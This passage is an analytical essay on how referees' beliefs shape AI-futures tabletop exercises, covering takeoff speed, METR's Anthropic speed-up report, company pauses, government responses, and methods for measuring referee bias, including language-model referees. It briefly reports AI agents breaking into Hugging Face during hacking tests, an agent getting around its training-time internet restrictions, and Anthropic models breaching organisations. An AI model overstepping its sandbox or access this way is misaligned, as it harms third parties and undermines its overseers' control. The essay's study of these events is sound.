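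Players often have the president bar the company from adding chips or staff. If the company obeys, a referee who puts the total at 0.8 should rule that research gradually slows down, so the order works, while one who puts it at 1.2 should rule that research keeps speeding up despite the order.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and say it has been rising. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain goes with one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. Over five points, gains of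 15 per cent per point compound to double research productivity (1.15⁵ = 2.01), while gains of 9 per cent raise it by about half (1.09⁵ = 1.54). So the accelerating referee needs to believe that doubling the length of task an AI can do also doubles how productive AI researchers are.

The paper gives several reasons why the loop could weaken. AI might help with only some parts of research and leave human judgement as the bottleneck, or companies might run out of good data or of computing power for experiments. AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at diplomacy or medicine. Even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them. A facilitator who announces in one turn that AI has automated AI research, and in the next that superintelligence has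 arrived, has assumed that AI's ability keeps up with that difficulty.

The 9 per cent estimate doesn't prove her wrong, however, because in a METR note of July 2026 two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A referee could reasonably hold either view, but she should be able to say which side of the threshold she is on.

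### A measured speed-up, with the evidence blacked out

The best recent evidence on this question comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, again with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

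Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam, who is less impressed, thinks part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's view deserves some weight because it has seen data that they haven't, but it also acknowledges that its base period may have been unusually slow.

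Even if METR is right about the speed-up, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration may not be met. That condition concerns what happens when staff and chips stop growing, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout. A referee can use the report to justify a faster pace in the opening turns, but it gives her less support for ruling that a freeze on new chips would fail.

The report should also make organisers careful about using AI company employees as experts. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An employee asked to rule on research speed might well apply her estimate of her own 12-fold speedup to a company that is working only twice as fast.

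### Forecasters who were too slow and too fast

Choosing a referee who knows the field won't necessarily avoid all this, because experts have made large errors in both directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both forecasts used a demanding definition and assumed it would arrive before 2100. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A referee who adopted the median expert's view as the safe choice would probably have made AI advance too slowly.

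In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, even a METR employee describes making forecasts that felt much too conservative a month later. The best measured model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the faster trend but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

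Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that METR's team hadn't expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The AI Futures Project erred the other way. When it graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, it found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the nine months before superintelligence in its tabletop exercise would become about 14, and the president would have four or five three-month rounds instead of three.

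Mowshowitz says that the speed-up METR reported at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says that the scenario's forecasts exceed the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than 100 times. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of research at Anthropic and Naam is comparing the length of task that AI can finish at OpenAI and Google, so we can't conclude that the scenario is simply too fast. The original forecast linked the two measures, since it expected research to speed up as AI completed longer tasks. If research can double in speed while AI still fails at most long tasks, a referee should rule on research speed and task length separately.

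A referee's beliefs also change with the news. Someone who refereed one session in January 2026 and another in November could have ruled quite differently on the same project if events in between had surprised her. Organisers who pool sessions from several years should record each session's date as well as its referee.

### Companies that paused

Beliefs about institutions are harder to test, because governments and companies don't publish figures like doubling times for their own behavior. Before 2026, a referee judging whether an AI company would stop training had to rely mostly on voluntary promises, but events that year provide a few actual cases.

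In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported a broader pause that month, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it planned to release in October.

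Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had stopped external tests of hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A referee who always rules that no company pauses is therefore wrong. But these pauses were mostly short and partial, and the companies chose them after their own systems had caused trouble. They are weak evidence of whether a company would obey an order to stop when nothing had gone wrong, or would stop for a year. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

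Two companies out of two is also a tiny sample. If each company independently had only a 22 per cent chance of pausing after such an incident, both would still pause about one time in twenty. The sample probably also overrepresents companies that pause, because a company that hid an incident and carried on wouldn't appear in it.

Short pauses also set a company back less than players tend to fear. With a four-month doubling time, a company that stopped all progress for two weeks would have a time horizon about 8 per cent shorter than if it had continued. With an 89-day doubling time, it would be about 10 per cent shorter. A referee who rules that a two-week pause lets China win the race has to believe that the two sides are almost level, or that progress is far faster than any of these measurements. METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast in October came after Anthropic's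 own pause.

Anthropic may soon provide a harder case. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that the company has set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company. In August it said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR's central estimate for October is right at the threshold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 years of progress per year, so the company could defend either answer. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Referees usually announce that a system has crossed a threshold like this, as though everybody would know. They could instead give the company's player the range and let that player decide whether to admit crossing it.

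### Governments that signed and talked

The belief that "the state takes over quickly" has much less support. On 29 September, about 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies signed voluntarily, and no court can enforce it. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

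Binding law took longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those 18 months fit inside a single turn of Intelligence Rising, but the AI Futures Project's exercise would end long before the law took effect. This example supports a facilitator in a fast game who rules that legislation arrives too late, but applying the same delay to an accord or an executive order would be a mistake.

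After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government also announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted Chinese help once they suspected a rogue AI, and they could ask for it through such a channel. But a referee couldn't infer from the channel's existence that Beijing would answer honestly, let alone accept inspectors or a joint pause.

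| Common ruling | What the events of 2026 suggest |
|---|---|
| No company pauses | Contradicted for short, partial pauses after a company's own incident |
| A company obeys a government order to pause | Untested by these events, because the companies chose to pause |
| The state takes over quickly | No support; the federal response was a voluntary accord |
| Governments do nothing until it is too late | Contradicted in part, though the accord has no legal force |
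| Legislation takes longer than a year | Supported by one state law |
| Rival powers refuse to talk | Contradicted; whether they would accept limits remains untested |

The federal response could look quite different after an incident that killed people. The president at the time also opposed regulating AI, so a referee whose game has a different president should give these months less weight. But she shouldn't raise the odds of a takeover to near certainty just because the stakes are higher, since in 2026 the companies' own warnings about the stakes led to a document without legal force.

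If a company's agents have just broken into another firm, a referee could reasonably start with better than even odds that the company pauses some training for between two weeks and two months. If the president orders the same company to stop everything for a year, the referee has no comparable event to base her odds on, and she should tell the players that the odds are her own judgment.

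## Measuring the referee's share of a result

Suppose a player acting as president orders an AI company to stop all training for a year, and the order fails. The player may have drafted it badly, the company's player may have found a way around it, or the referee may believe that companies ignore such orders. An analyst can't tell which of these explains the failure from the outcome of one game.

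Running the game ten times with new players and the same referee shows how much the players affect the result. But if the order fails nine times, the same person ruled on all nine failures, and running more games wouldn't remove that person's influence. Changing the referee doesn't isolate the referee's effect if the players change too, as they did in Intelligence Rising. The CSIS team could study its doubtful missile assumption because it varied the assumption while keeping the combat rules fixed. To study a referee's beliefs in the same way, an organiser has to give different referees the same moves.

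### Who has tried it

Very few people have measured how much the referee contributes to a game's result. For their 2023 review, *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, Wilden, Nasim and colleagues searched for a decade of research on wargame adjudication and benchmarking and kept 14 of the 53 papers they found. They found no common method for analysing games, which makes results hard to reproduce. There is also little research on AI referees. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames for *Shall We Play a Game?* and found few attempts to automate games in which players can propose anything and referees can rule as they see fit.

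Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often human referees agree in exercises about advanced AI. For military games, *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) claims agreement of 0.84 to 0.92 among human adjudicators on 500 rulings. This preprint deserves little weight because other claims in it are hard to believe. For example, it says the model was trained on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) but also that training processed 2 trillion, which would mean about a thousand passes through the data.

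In the closest real test, *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had language models referee 378 player actions a second time. The actions came from nine games about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The players followed a script that gave each action a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against. A referee turned these into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the original die rolls, so an outcome could change only if the ruling changed.

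In one example, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The exercise's rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein compared free rulings with semi-rigid ones, in which the model started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each ruled on the actions more than once under both methods.

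| Comparison | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

In the last row, the two models differed on 17.5 per cent of outcomes under free rulings, but each model's own repeated rulings also differed about 15 per cent of the time. Only about 3 percentage points therefore reflect a lasting difference between the models, and Epstein warns that nine games are too few to confirm even that. Starting from a rulebook reduced the noise far more than choosing the better of the two models would have.

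A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Of these, 24 changed from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the overall success rate rose only from 72 to 74 per cent. An organiser who checked only that rate would have seen almost no effect.

Some of the exercise's findings were much more fragile than others. One fragile finding, that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and that count changed whenever a model ruled a second time. Another finding, that the actors adopted a condition for releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every referee, except in one repeat run, where it held in eight.

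Epstein therefore suggests counting the rulings behind each finding. An organiser can do this from the session's records before recruiting a second referee. In the online game of Intelligence Rising, Alphabet's failure to build AGI depended heavily on one ruling about how many of its researchers survived an attack.

The study is a preprint without peer review, and Epstein founded the company that makes the exercise. No human referee took part. Two language models that read the same short briefing may differ much less than two people who disagree about takeoff speed, so the 3-point gap isn't an estimate of how much human referees would differ.

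### The same test with human referees

An organiser could run a similar test with people in an afternoon or two. She would choose about 40 moves from past sessions and write a page on each, giving the order, the arguments for and against it, and the ground truth at that moment. She would leave out the original ruling and everything after it.

Before seeing any moves, each referee writes down her forecasts, such as how fast time horizons will grow and how likely a company is to obey an order to pause. She then works alone to give each move a probability of success. An analyst can learn more from probabilities than from yes-or-no rulings, because two referees who nearly agree can still give opposite rulings.

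The analyst then treats each probability as a sum:

ruling = average + move + referee + remainder.

The average covers all referees and all moves. The move term is how far above or below that average the referees as a group rate a move's chances. The referee term is how far one referee's rulings tend to be above or below her colleagues'. The remainder covers everything else, including inattention and strong opinions about a particular move. Researchers in education use the same approach, called generalisability theory, to measure how much a mark depends on who gave it.

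In an invented example, four referees rule on 40 moves, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance is 0.045 for the moves' averages, 0.0205 for the referees' averages, and 0.02 for the remainder. Both sets of averages include some of the remainder, so the analyst subtracts that part from each.

| Source of variation (invented figures) | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
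| Move | 0.045 − 0.02/4 | 0.04 | 50% |
| Referee | 0.0205 − 0.02/40 | 0.02 | 25% |
| Remainder | none needed | 0.02 | 25% |

The referee accounts for a quarter of the variation. A variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so a referee one standard deviation more generous than average would give an even-odds move a 64 per cent chance, and one equally strict would give it 36 per cent. The slow, middle and fast referees who ruled on the 160-hour research project gave it chances of 27, 44 and 63 per cent. Their standard deviation is 18 points, so the invented variance of 0.02 isn't extreme.

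Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the moves. For one referee it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02), or 0.5. Averaging across four referees divides the referee and remainder variances by four, so reliability rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8.

With only four referees, these figures would be very rough. If referees' leanings follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the referee's share would run from about 9 per cent to well over half. Ten referees with the same results would narrow it to between 13 and 53 per cent. Adding moves would hardly help, because four referees are too few to show how much referees differ in general. An organiser with a fixed budget should probably recruit more referees and give each fewer moves.

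The analyst should also examine research moves and government moves separately. Suppose one referee expects a fast takeoff and gives AI research moves 15 points more than her colleagues do, but gives government moves 15 points less because she thinks governments will be too slow. If half the moves are of each kind, her overall average will match her colleagues'. The calculation will then show no referee effect, and the effect of her beliefs will appear only in the remainder.

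If referees who forecast fast AI progress also give research projects better odds, their beliefs about AI are a likely cause of the differences between referees. With ten referees, though, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Referees also have to give their forecasts before they rule on any projects, because a referee who has just let 15 projects succeed may adjust her forecast to match.

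The organiser can separate noise from firm opinions about particular moves by asking the referees to rule on some moves again a few weeks later, when they have forgotten their first answers. If Epstein had skipped this step, the free rulings would have made Opus and Gemini look like referees with very different beliefs.

Ideally, someone other than the organiser would run the test. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) recommends an independent board with the power to examine a game's assumptions, adjudication and analysis, and advises against letting sponsors or other important stakeholders adjudicate.

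### What agreement can hide

If all four referees in the invented example overrated every move by 15 points, the average would rise by 15 points, but the referee's share would stay at 25 per cent and the reliability of the four-referee average at 0.8. Comparing referees only with one another can't detect an error they all make.

Epstein's results contain a possible case of this. The players claimed an average chance of success of 58.5 per cent, while the AI referees' averages ranged from 67 to 77 per cent and the rulebook's was 74 per cent. The referees may have been too lenient, or the scripted claims may have been too low. The referees' similar averages don't help decide between these explanations.

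As with an expert panel, the organiser needs referees with different backgrounds and an outside reference to compare their rulings with, such as the record of what AI companies did after their own incidents in 2026.

### Replaying whole games

Re-ruling on recorded moves leaves out what the players would have done next under the new rulings. It also underestimates the referee's influence. A strict referee in a real session would have produced a different world by the third turn, but in the test every referee starts from the ground truth the original referee created.

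Even a moderate leaning can have a large effect on a whole game. Suppose a pause succeeds only if the company obeys, the courts uphold the order and a foreign rival agrees to slow down. If the strict referee gives each step a 36 per cent chance and the generous referee gives each 64 per cent, the pause succeeds in about 5 per cent of games under the first and 26 per cent under the second. These figures don't account for players changing their plans.

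Organisers could measure the referee's full effect by assigning groups of players to referees at random and running the game from the start. Epstein chose not to replay whole games, rightly reasoning that once two games diverge, nobody can trace a difference on turn five to a particular ruling. But with enough groups, a lasting difference between referees in how their games end would be the referee's total effect, including everything the players did in response to her.

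However, this requires many games. If the pause holds in 60 per cent of games under one referee and 40 per cent under another, organisers would need nearly 100 games with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With ten players and four hours a game, that is about 8,000 hours of players' time. Intelligence Rising's facilitators took almost four years to run 43 games. By comparison, ten referees who each spent five minutes on each of 40 recorded moves would need about 33 hours in total. A very large difference would take fewer games to detect. About ten with each referee would usually be enough to distinguish 80 per cent from 20.

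A quicker compromise is to replay only the turn after an important ruling. The organiser gives 20 new groups the same history, tells half of them that the company obeyed and the other half that it refused, and records what each group does next. This takes about half an hour per group and shows directly how much players' decisions depend on the ruling.

### A language model as referee

Language models make re-ruling much easier, because a model can rule on the same move a hundred times without fatigue or any memory of its last answer. Averaging those rulings reduces the noise, but not any bias that comes from the model's training or its prompt. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing the same steak a hundred times while the butcher rests a thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight.

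In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied 21 AI judges and found that many that gave consistent verdicts also had severe position bias, meaning that their verdicts depended on the order of the answers. An organiser who uses a model as referee should therefore have it judge each disputed move twice, once with the president's arguments first and once with the company's first.

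A model's prompt can matter as much as its training. League and Dawson ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. When the players chose their own aims, the countries avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the models were players, not referees. Still, the experiment suggests that an organiser could change an AI referee's rulings with one sentence, such as telling it to make the consequences dramatic.

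Models may also repeat familiar stories. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on *AI 2027* might similarly steer an exercise towards that plot, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The US Army War College's experience shows how beliefs can enter adjudication through an organiser's own documents. According to its account in War Room, faculty loaded course material, the scenario and each team's private instructions into the language model that recommended outcomes, and told it to rely mainly on these. The model's own criteria resembled the curriculum, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the model had been told to rely on course material.

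The faculty decided the outcomes of large battles themselves, and the model filled in the losses. After one Chinese landing, for example, it put the losses of two amphibious brigades at about 70 per cent. Instructors sometimes had to correct details the model had invented. The groups used different commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often through instructors' own subscriptions, so different classes may have had different referees. The account doesn't compare their rulings. Students also used language models to help write their plans. Research that Epstein cites found that models tend to favour text they wrote, so a model could have favoured a plan it had helped to write.

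A model may be most useful for showing how much a ruling depends on a stated belief. An organiser could have one model rule on 40 moves while assuming that time horizons double every 196 days, then rule on the same moves assuming 89 days. A human referee can't switch beliefs so easily. But the organiser should check that the model applies the belief. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), which describes work for the CIA, found that a small model, Mistral 7B, often favoured negotiation even when this didn't fit its assigned character. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. Both models are old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

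Nobody has compared a language model with a person on the same moves from an AI exercise, so there is no good evidence yet that the model is a better referee. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the recorded actions without seeing the models' answers, and calls this the only test of which rulings are right. That is too strong, since two wargamers can share an error as easily as two models can, but the test would show whether the models rule very differently from people.
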